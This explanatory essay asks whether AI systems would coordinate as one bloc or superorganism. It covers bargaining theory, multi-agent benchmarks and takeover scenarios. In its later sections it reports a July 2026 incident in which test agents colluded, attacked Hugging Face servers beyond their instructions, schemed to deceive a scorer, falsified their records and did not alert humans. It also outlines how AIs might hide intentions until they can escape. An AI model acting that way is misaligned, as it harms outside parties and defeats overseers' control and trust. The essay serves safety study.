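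The essay adds an argument that doesn't depend on reading code. In its example, a tribe's land attracts two colonial powers that hate each other, and the tribe offers to help one against the other. But the powers meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other much better. Before the tribe next meets with them, the rival has learned of the offer and made a better one, and the two have agreed to divide the land. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who writes forecasts about AI, has made the same comparison, noting that European powers fought each other constantly yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully.

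Barasz and colleagues also describe a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. They defend this by joking that nobody feels obliged to infect their friends with the common cold to repay the virus for not mutating and putting them in hospital. Humans who cooperated with AIs whatever the AIs did would be in a similar position to the virus. But humans can respond to what AIs do even if they can't read the AIs' code, and their response matters for as long as they control the power supply.

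The war example gives a rough idea of what people could ask for. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of beating a united bloc of AIs, and the war would destroy 2 of the 100 units. Humans could then expect about 1 unit from fighting, and the AIs about 97. Both sides would do better with a peace deal that gave humanity between about 1 and 3 units. That might be enough for people to live on very comfortably if the AIs expanded into space. But humanity's chances in a war could fall after the deal, and the AIs could then break it.

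Hanson has suggested that law might solve this problem. If AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, people could live off their property as if retired. Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need law to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to preserve human institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. This reply is strong if AIs can merge, but Hanson's suggestion still stands if they can only trade.

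*AI rights for human safety* defends a version of it. Economic rights would let AIs make many small trades with people over a long period, and the AIs would gain far more from these trades than they could from war. One reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything.

Dai's post also suggests that the AIs safest for people would miss out on any large advantages of merging. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that refuses such control, since they could hardly build a successor that satisfied both.

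### Reasons to doubt the single bloc

Hanson finds it quite implausible that all AIs would naturally merge to escape the checks that competition puts on them. In an online exchange about his view, Kokotajlo compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans, and said horses lost out partly because they were bad at coordinating. A sceptic replied that horses didn't build humans, and that humans didn't start out in a horse society, each serving a particular horse. AIs will start out serving particular people and companies, who will have a chance to shape what the AIs want.

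Kokotajlo responded with an imaginary Atlantis, whose natives hire European workers and engineers but whose religion forbids them to learn European science. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. He thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose power long before that, even though every European arrived as an employee or a slave. The story is persuasive about what happens if the newcomers want to take over, but it does less to explain why newcomers from rival nations, working for different Atlanteans, would all want to take over together.

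Another objection, made by a commenter on a LessWrong essay about AIs defeating humanity, is that nearly every proposed method by which AIs could come to trust each other would also help people oversee them. If one AI can examine another and learn its real aims, the company that owns the second AI could use the same tool. The company also has full access to that AI, which a rival firm's AI normally doesn't. So if AIs could easily make binding deals, people could also catch them planning to do so.

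This argument seems right for AIs near the human level, when people understand roughly as much about AI systems as the systems do, but weaker for superintelligences, which might invent methods that people never learn about. It might still help there, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so a simple program that people trust could confirm a proof that no human could follow. But people would also need to know that the proved statement meant what they hoped, since a proof that an AI will obey a rule doesn't help if nobody can tell what the rule permits.

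The AIs might also fail to agree. Barasz and colleagues remark that it is easier to imagine two agents cooperating than three agents dividing a prize that they lose unless a majority accepts a split. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 units each and leave C with nothing. C can offer A 60 and keep 40, and B can then offer C 50. Whatever the current agreement, whoever gets least can offer one of the others a better deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that bargaining between AI systems could break down catastrophically even if each system did what its developers wanted. It argues that people can't safely leave the problem to the AIs, and that developers should coordinate beforehand.

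AIs also would not all have to join the same side. A reader of the *Common-Sense Case* expected AIs that partly share human values to ally with people, and AIs with no such values to form an opposing alliance in response, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Humanity would then be the junior partner in one of the two alliances.

So a single bloc looks possible but far from certain, and it depends on verification methods that don't yet exist. AIs could also unite without making any deals.

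### One model running as many copies

*AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to make many copies of a trained AI and let the copies share what they learn. If the copies cooperate, they can do more than any one of them could alone, and it may become useful to think of the group as one AGI.

Kokotajlo thinks this could leave very few minds in charge. He told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that there might be one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He said "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything, and that nobody yet knows how to choose those minds' values.

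If he is right, bargaining also becomes much easier. Ten million independent agents form about 50 trillion pairs, each a possible source of conflict, whereas ten models form only 45. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, similarly argues that coordination costs now limit the size of companies and that AGI might remove that limit.

Whether a million copies are one agent or a million depends on why we are asking. The copies have the same origin and share its flaws, but each has its own instructions and recent experience. If a buyer and a seller each used a copy of the same model to negotiate the price of a house, the copies would be two agents with opposed aims in that negotiation, even though their neural networks are identical.

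The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself has the same ambiguity. The two negotiators would count as copies and cooperate if their code means only the neural network, but they would count as different programs and defect if it also includes their instructions. Real AI systems follow no such rule, so people would have to run experiments to learn how copies with different instructions behave.

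One practical test of the danger is whether an outsider could set the copies against each other. Suppose the company that owns a model rewards some copies, with whatever they value, for reporting others that misbehave. If the reports are honest, the company is dealing with many agents and can use some to control the rest. But if the copies cover for each other because they all want the same outcome, it is dealing with one agent, even if they have never exchanged a message. The answer could also change with the stakes, since copies might compete sincerely over house prices for years and still act together when they had a chance to take control.

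## Whether one mind or many gets more from the same computing power

Even copies that all want the same outcome have to divide up the work and tell each other what they find. A single mind doesn't, but it may have to do things one at a time. Suppose a project has a fixed number of computers and can use them to run either one very capable AI or many lesser ones. If the single AI would get far more done, a lone system is more likely to gain power. But people have reason to fear cooperative groups if the many AIs would get far more done, even if no AI ever becomes much smarter than a person.

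### Five cats and one human

One reader of Sotala's 2012 post argued that a given amount of brain matter or computing power achieves much more as one organism than as several, since a human easily solves problems that five cats never could, however well they cooperated. Another reader objected that this compares cat intelligence with human intelligence, and that a fair test would compare cats in a group with cats on their own. This reader added that nobody could build the internet or reach space alone, because both took the research of millions of people over centuries.

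Both comparisons are unfair. A cat's brain weighs about 30 grams and a human's about 1,350, so about 45 cats have as much brain matter as one person. They would still fail, but largely because cats have no language and can't learn algebra. The example shows that a better kind of brain beats a worse kind, which is little evidence of whether one good mind beats several. The second example compares millions of brains working over centuries with one brain working for one lifetime. A fair comparison would be with a single mind as large as a million brains, and no such mind has ever existed.

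A third reader joked that the first should wait until someone builds a universal Turing machine out of a colony of cats. The joke contains a serious argument. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and its parts can be very simple. A brain is also a collection of parts, each far simpler than a cat, so a mind differs from a team mainly in how much information its parts exchange and how fast. For example, the two halves of a human brain exchange information directly through nerve fibres, while two colleagues have to talk.

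Vadim Kosoy's objection to Vinding, that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, rests on this bottleneck. In the same comment on *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Kosoy cautioned that nobody knows the laws by which intelligence scales, so the first superhuman AIs might each still be weaker than human society in some ways.

Yudkowsky has used a chess game to illustrate how poorly a group's ability can scale with its size. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against "the World", tens of thousands of people who voted online on each move. The World played well, but Kasparov won. The voters together had vastly more brain matter than he did, though most were much weaker players, and voting is a crude way to combine what people know.

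### Amdahl's law

Some work can't be shared out at all, because each step needs the result of the one before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely this limits the gains from adding processors. The rule that now has his name is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Here s is the share of the task that must happen in sequence, and N is the number of equal workers. Suppose a task takes one worker 1,000 hours, of which 100 hours are sequential and 900 can be divided. With 1,000 workers, the divisible part takes 54 minutes, but the sequential part still takes 100 hours. The total is 100.9 hours, about 9.9 times as fast as one worker. A million workers would still be less than ten times as fast. One mind that runs 100 times faster speeds up both parts and finishes in ten hours.

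The workers lose here even though they have ten times as much total computing power as the fast mind. The outcome depends on s, as this table of speed-ups shows:

| Share in sequence | 1,000 equal workers | One mind 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 100 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100 |

The workers finish sooner only if less than about 0.9 per cent of the task is sequential. The law overestimates their speed because it leaves out the time they spend talking to each other.

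In another way, the comparison is unfair to the group. The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. Suppose a plan takes one worker 100 hours to write, and there are then 100,000 hours of separate jobs to do, such as searching computers for security flaws. A thousand workers finish in 200 hours, while the fast mind needs 1,001. A group with large, repetitive aims can therefore benefit from having many workers.

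The fast mind also has to be possible, and a thousand slow chips can't simply be swapped for one that is a thousand times faster. Sotala (2012) lists greater serial speed and greater parallel speed as separate advantages of digital minds, and hardware that provides one doesn't automatically provide the other. Adding chips to a data centre today mostly lets a company run more copies of its model, each thinking at about the same pace as before. If a lone AI and a group of its copies run on the same kind of chip, they do the sequential part of a task equally fast, and the group can only gain from its extra members. So Amdahl's law is a strong reason to expect fast digital minds to outpace humans, but a weaker reason to expect one digital mind to outpace many.

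Self-improvement has a similar limit, which the exponent λ represents in Jones's model of research. If λ is 0.5, having a hundred times as many AI researchers makes progress only ten times as fast.

### Tests at equal budgets

The arguments so far concern ideal workers. Since 2025 several groups have compared real AI agents working alone and in teams. The broadest comparison comes from Google and MIT, where Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

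- In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined up their answers without checking them.
- In centralised teams, a lead agent gave out the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let members talk to each other.

That made 260 combinations of model, team and task, because one model was no longer available for the last two tests. The researchers used the same tools and instructions throughout and matched the reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A team therefore had to divide among its members the tokens that a single agent could use for its own reasoning.

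| Task | One agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Running command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns give the change relative to the single agent, so the best team on financial analysis succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the results, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but they did much better on one task and much worse on another.

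Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. Financial questions were easy to divide into separate parts. One agent could follow news about regulation while another read a company's official filings and a third studied its operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent tended to run out of turns before it had looked at enough sources. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To build a wall out of the stone diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and messages used up the tokens it needed for thinking.

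The result depended on whether a task's later steps relied on its earlier ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain it, because financial analysis and Minecraft planning were almost equally complex by the researchers' measure.

They also report that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination remains. If this is right, teams should become less useful on a given kind of task as models improve. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. It fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the two tests the researchers ran on software bugs and command-line jobs. But in their statistical model, the effect was no longer clearly different from zero once they allowed for similarities between results from the same test. The office tasks are also an exception, since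 single agents succeeded on 63 per cent of them and debating teams still did slightly better.

These experiments are also small, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The bug-fixing and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each combination, so a single result could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

### More agents or just more thinking?

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) looks much more favourable to teams. It describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and sends other agents to search for the answers at the same time. On the company's internal test of research tasks, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as its helpers, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. When both were asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the team found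 the answers by dividing up the list, while the lone agent searched slowly and failed.

However, the team also used more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve a problem. In its analysis of a separate web-search test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

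Its results also fit Amdahl's law. Running agents and searches in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent, a tenfold speed-up. That is possible only if at most a tenth of the work is sequential, so these questions must have divided very well. Anthropic warns that most programming work divides less well than research, and that teams are a poor choice when every agent needs to know everything the others know.

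Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the number of tokens Sonnet 3.7 could use did. This doesn't settle whether one large AI beats many small ones on the same chips, because the comparison leaves out the computing power used to train the better model.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a lone agent with five kinds of team, allowing each the same amount of thinking. They used two openly available models and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. The questions required finding several facts in a row, such as a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the place. With only 100 tokens for thinking, too few for any useful reasoning, debating teams answered 37 per cent of the questions correctly on average and lone agents 29 per cent. With 500 tokens, lone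 agents reached 39 per cent and debating teams 38 per cent. Tran and Kiela conclude that at every token limit above the smallest, the lone agent was either the best or too close to the best to distinguish from it.

Individual results were less consistent. On one set of questions with a 500-token budget, a lone Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 per cent and a debating team scored 66. Tran and Kiela suspect that the budgets weren't equal in practice. A lone Gemini often stopped thinking well before its limit, while a team made several calls to the model and so did more thinking under the same nominal budget.

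They explain the lone agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. According to the theorem, processing information can't add to what it reveals about something else. If one agent reads a whole file and writes a summary, a second agent that sees only the summary can't learn more about the answer than the file contained. An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the file. Real models are far from ideal. They lose track of facts in the middle of long documents, and irrelevant material makes them less accurate, so several agents that each read a short part can sometimes beat one that reads everything badly.

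### When conversation helps

Many studies that praise teams compare them with a single quick answer from one model, which takes much less computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies using fairer comparisons, such as letting the lone model answer the same question several times and choose the most common answer. Teams had beaten one quick answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared under the fairer comparisons. Teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models that took several samples or had a matched budget.

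In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, the gains came from making extra attempts, and debate removed some of them. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, while a simple vote on five agents' answers before they debated was right 74.7 per cent of the time. After the debate, accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent.

Five copies that answer separately and then vote are still a kind of group, even though they never speak to each other, so this result doesn't show that one mind beats many. A superorganism should therefore often keep its members apart while they think, then combine their answers with a simple rule.

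A small model in the same paper explains how debate can make good agents worse. Suppose that in each round, an agent that is wrong changes to the right answer with probability 0.3, and an agent that is right changes to a wrong one with probability 0.1. Accuracy then moves towards

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75 per cent

One round raises the share of agents who are right from 60 per cent to 66, but lowers it from 90 per cent to 84. Real agents don't change their minds at constant rates, because the number of others who disagree with them matters, but the model gives one possible reason why teams help most where single agents are weak.

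Agents gain more from talking when they know different things. If they all have the same evidence, talking can't give them any more of it, though it may make them think longer. Suppose three agents each see one coin that is hidden from the other two, and they want to know whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or even two of the coins gives an agent no information about the answer, but knowing all three settles it. The agents therefore have to exchange messages, however long each one thinks alone.

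Agents with different pieces of evidence can still fail to combine them. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents had to pool evidence that was split between them to choose correctly from four options. After debating, they did worse than random guessing. The experiment used one openly available model on one kind of puzzle, so stronger agents might do much better. Still, dividing up knowledge isn't enough, because an agent has to recognise which piece matters and pass it on.

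### How large can a team grow?

The number of messages agents have to read can grow much faster than the number of agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the computing used by a debate in which each agent reads every other agent's last message. If an agent's answer is as long as the question, a two-round debate between five agents uses as much computing as 20 separate answers, and one between ten agents uses as much as 65. Doubling the number of agents more than triples the computing, and most of the increase comes from agents reading each other's messages.

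Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. A lone agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, a team with a lead agent about 28, and a hybrid team about 44. Extending their curve to ten agents gives about 157 turns, or 22 times the number for one agent. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own thinking once a team has more than three or four members. When they tested two Gemini models in teams of up to nine agents, the weaker model did best with seven.

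*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the study measured how many tokens each agent used, which fell as the team grew to about eight and then rose. The total number of tokens rose throughout. The paper's title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, which argued that adding people to a late project makes it later.

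Today's teams stop growing efficiently once they have a handful of members. This doesn't rule out superorganisms, because Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, which could communicate only in words. Large human organisations also manage without having everyone talk to everyone. Kim and colleagues mention that AIs might one day share their internal states directly. That could change how the work of coordination grows with team size, and would be a step towards the merged minds that Sotala and Valpola imagined. But nobody has shown that it would remove the need to decide what to share.

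### Strength in numbers

A group that wastes most of its computing power could still be dangerous if it had enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them.

He started from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Using rounded figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ a second. Whoever trained it could then use the same computers to run copies:

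10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

That is 300 million copies working for a year. Karnofsky estimates that this workforce would be over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces. The copies could grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware, or by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

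The result depends on how much computing power each copy is assumed to need. If a copy needed a hundred times as much, the first population would be 3 million. That would still be larger than any technology company's research staff, but the population would have to grow a great deal to rival humanity.

People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky thinks the AIs would prepare for this by behaving well until they had somewhere safe to run. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or take over a company's computers while still appearing to do its work. From there they could develop weapons and recruit more allies. Karnofsky also thinks keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. If computing power were for sale everywhere, one escaped AI could rent some and copy itself. He describes this situation in Shulman's phrase as "dry tinder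 everywhere, waiting for sparks". A takeover that began with a single AI would then be carried out by a group of copies.

The main objection is that all this assumes the AIs can coordinate. One reader pointed out that Karnofsky's scenario seems to need a central body that keeps a detailed, constantly updated picture of the world and turns it into plans for the whole population. Karnofsky makes the assumption openly. He asks readers to suppose that people "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that work together against them, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't go into how the AIs would do this, though they could open email accounts and write to each other.

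The AIs could exchange messages by email, but the experiments with teams suggest that working together is harder than exchanging messages. A population of 300 million would be too large to hold a debate, but it could form a hierarchy. If each coordinator managed ten others, nine levels would be enough. Each level would have to summarise what it heard from the level below, and every summary would lose some information.

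However, much of the work in Karnofsky's scenario is easy to divide. Copies can look for security flaws, trade on markets or approach possible human allies without knowing much about what the others are doing. Only a few parts, such as choosing when to strike, require a single plan and good timing. Even if poor coordination wasted 90 per cent of the AIs' effort, they would still do the work of 30 million people, about ten times the number in the US armed forces by Karnofsky's comparison.

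Disagreement about aims would hurt the AIs much more than waste would. Karnofsky's answer to people who hope for a balance of power, that only the total strength of AIs and humans matters, is true only if the AIs are on the same side. If half of the 300 million AIs worked loyally for people, humanity would have 150 million skilled defenders who could think as fast as the attackers and watch the same networks.

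## Whether groups of AI agents hold together in practice

Shulman and Hanson could only guess how well copies of a mind would stick together, because nobody could run a thousand capable copies and watch. OpenAI did so by accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found each other during a test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

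The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

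### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate closed environments, with some of its usual safeguards off to measure their full ability. The agents' instructions were to use only the specified flaw.

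Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal service the agents shared. Others found it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Agents had left each other similar notes during training since May, but OpenAI had erased those when it rebuilt the service in early July.

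Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a nonexistent scorer, and newcomers picked up the mistake from the message board.

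Hugging Face became the main target on 11 July, when one agent showed that it could extract data from the company's servers. Until then, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had been involved in the attack, and within hours over 90 per cent had been. According to OpenAI's technical report, by the time the attack ended, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

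Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI tools had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

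### What the agents were after

Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), described agents searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. The investigators found that most were more interested in how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. One agent could have several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
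|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of these agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others.

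The third reason in the table is more worrying than the first two. OpenAI describes some agents that began collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group, whether or not they helped with the agents' own tasks. People who fear a takeover expect AIs to gather power in this way, whatever their final aims are. In the transcripts, though, the agents sought this power to pass a test.

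One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found communication and concealment useful. The two views are compatible, because a group can do serious damage without planning to overpower people. In this case, several hundred agents attacked a company they had no grievance against because they were stuck on a test.

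More surprisingly, METR did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, including those that had not helped find it. Olson's reasoning about companies and lobbying implies that each agent should have worked on its own task and waited for the others to find the trick. Instead, most shared what they found and joined whichever project was active. Only a small fraction remained focused on their own tasks.

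The investigators also found only a few trades between agents, although Hanson expected contracts and trade to be the main things holding copies together. In one trade, two agents each agreed to run a process that the other needed. But the episode lasted less than a week, and the agents gave up little by sharing information. Agents might be less likely to keep helping each other without getting anything in return if they had to divide up money or computers for years.

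### How they divided the work

The group had no appointed leader, but one agent soon did much of the organising. It had the same task as the agent that started the board and a much larger budget, so the first agent handed over its notes and let it continue. The new coordinator reasoned that it should delegate work instead of owning everything. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with this coordinator.

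Most of the traffic was less formal. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and 19,000 questions or requests, but fewer than 4,000 that claimed tasks, proposed plans or told others to wait. They also invented personal mailboxes, but the first one stayed empty and another agent had to reinvent the idea.

They also adopted rules for shared property. An "owner" controlled a file, and agents used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal. Once, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

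The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to wait. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a teammate was blocking its work with constant updates and had ignored requests to pause.

The agents could not always tell who had sent a message. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, so readers could check that the same agent had sent them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it. Most of these agents were copies of a single model, but they still needed a way to identify one another.

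*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AIs can cause trouble: miscoordination, where agents with the same aim get in each other's way; conflict, where their aims differ; and collusion, where they cooperate when people want them not to. The July group colluded very effectively and miscoordinated often. Conflict was rarer, perhaps because the agents were not competing for a prize that only some of them could have.

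METR concluded that the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It was less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it may have distracted the agents. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. A lone agent would have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out on the first night.

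### Would they sacrifice themselves?

Some of the agents appeared to give up their own interests for the group, as a superorganism's members would. To learn about the scorer, the group needed members to submit their work and leave behind a program that would report what happened next. An agent stopped running once it submitted, so it could not use the report, and a faulty program might cause that agent to fail. One agent described submitting in this way as "altruistic" in its reasoning, and then did it.

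Other experiments risked an agent's whole attempt. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Greenblatt (2026) calls these volunteers "sacrificial" in his summary of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. One volunteer tried an action that others hoped would restart its environment. It never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning against repeating the test.

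Some volunteers hesitated until other agents pressed them. One promised to disable the program it was supposed to break into, then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. It decided to keep its promise, although METR could not confirm that it did. Another volunteer still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. Its peers urged it to sacrifice itself at once, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to nothing.

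That reasoning explains much of the apparent selflessness. The agents called a member "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they thought the scorer would disqualify it. A poisoned agent believed that it had little to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and that by giving up its attempt it can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3. By Hamilton's rule, the sacrifice is worthwhile even if the agent cares about each of the others only a hundredth as much as about itself:

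0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which is greater than 0.02

If the agent had a 50 per cent chance of passing, it would have to care about each of the others roughly a sixth as much as itself to volunteer. Members of a true superorganism would care about the others as much as themselves and volunteer in both cases. So sacrifices by agents with good prospects would be much stronger evidence of devotion to the group.

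The agent that first proposed the reporting programs faced a choice closer to this. It planned a more ambitious version that might have shown the others a way to cheat. It estimated that this version would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining the agent's own result. Minutes before submitting its work, it deleted the program. The agent put its own task first when the risk to that task was high, though this is only one case and the agent also thought that the group had most of the evidence it needed.

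Failing an attempt is also not much like dying, because every agent would stop running anyway when it submitted its work or ran out of budget. A volunteer gave up a score and some remaining time. Shulman's soldiers are willing to be deleted because they expect copies to carry on their plans, whereas these agents mostly gave up an attempt they already thought had failed.

### Who refused, and who told a human

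Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it wasn't supposed to attack outside systems, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking them too. OpenAI describes another agent that paused because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

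In that case, one agent dropped its doubts because another was confident. Hall had warned that a change of aims could spread through a network of AIs in minutes. The Hugging Face attack took hours to spread and changed the agents' actions more than their ultimate aims, but it started in much the same way, with agents accepting goals from each other.

Not every agent took part. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. OpenAI writes that "some agents" walked away, and quotes the reasoning of two. It adds that some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Neither account gives a total, but refusals were clearly uncommon. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent quickly joined it.

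The agents sometimes enforced limits on each other even while they broke into computers. One agent, which had access to someone else's email account, considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might be manipulating a real person, so it asked the group to approve or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it, and the first complied. The agents followed some ethical rules, presumably learned in training, but applied them very unevenly.

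No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it, fewer than one in 200. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few reported problems on the message board instead, as though the group were the proper authority.

The transcripts suggest that this silence came from indifference rather than loyalty. The agents reasoned constantly about hiding things from the scorer and from automatic security checks, but very rarely about hiding them from people. Nobody had offered them a reward for reporting or an easy way to do it, so the incident is a poor test of whether an outsider could set such copies against each other. It does show that people can't assume some of the copies will raise the alarm unprompted.

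The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. At least 96 agents had also falsified small parts of their own records while testing ways to trick the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were all obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The broad facts, such as the number of agents and messages, are more reliable than the findings about motives and concealment.

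### Copying or training?

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to fit what Shulman would expect, since copies of one mind cooperated quickly and on a large scale. The investigators noticed that agents often immediately understood each other's very cryptic messages, and suggest that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models.

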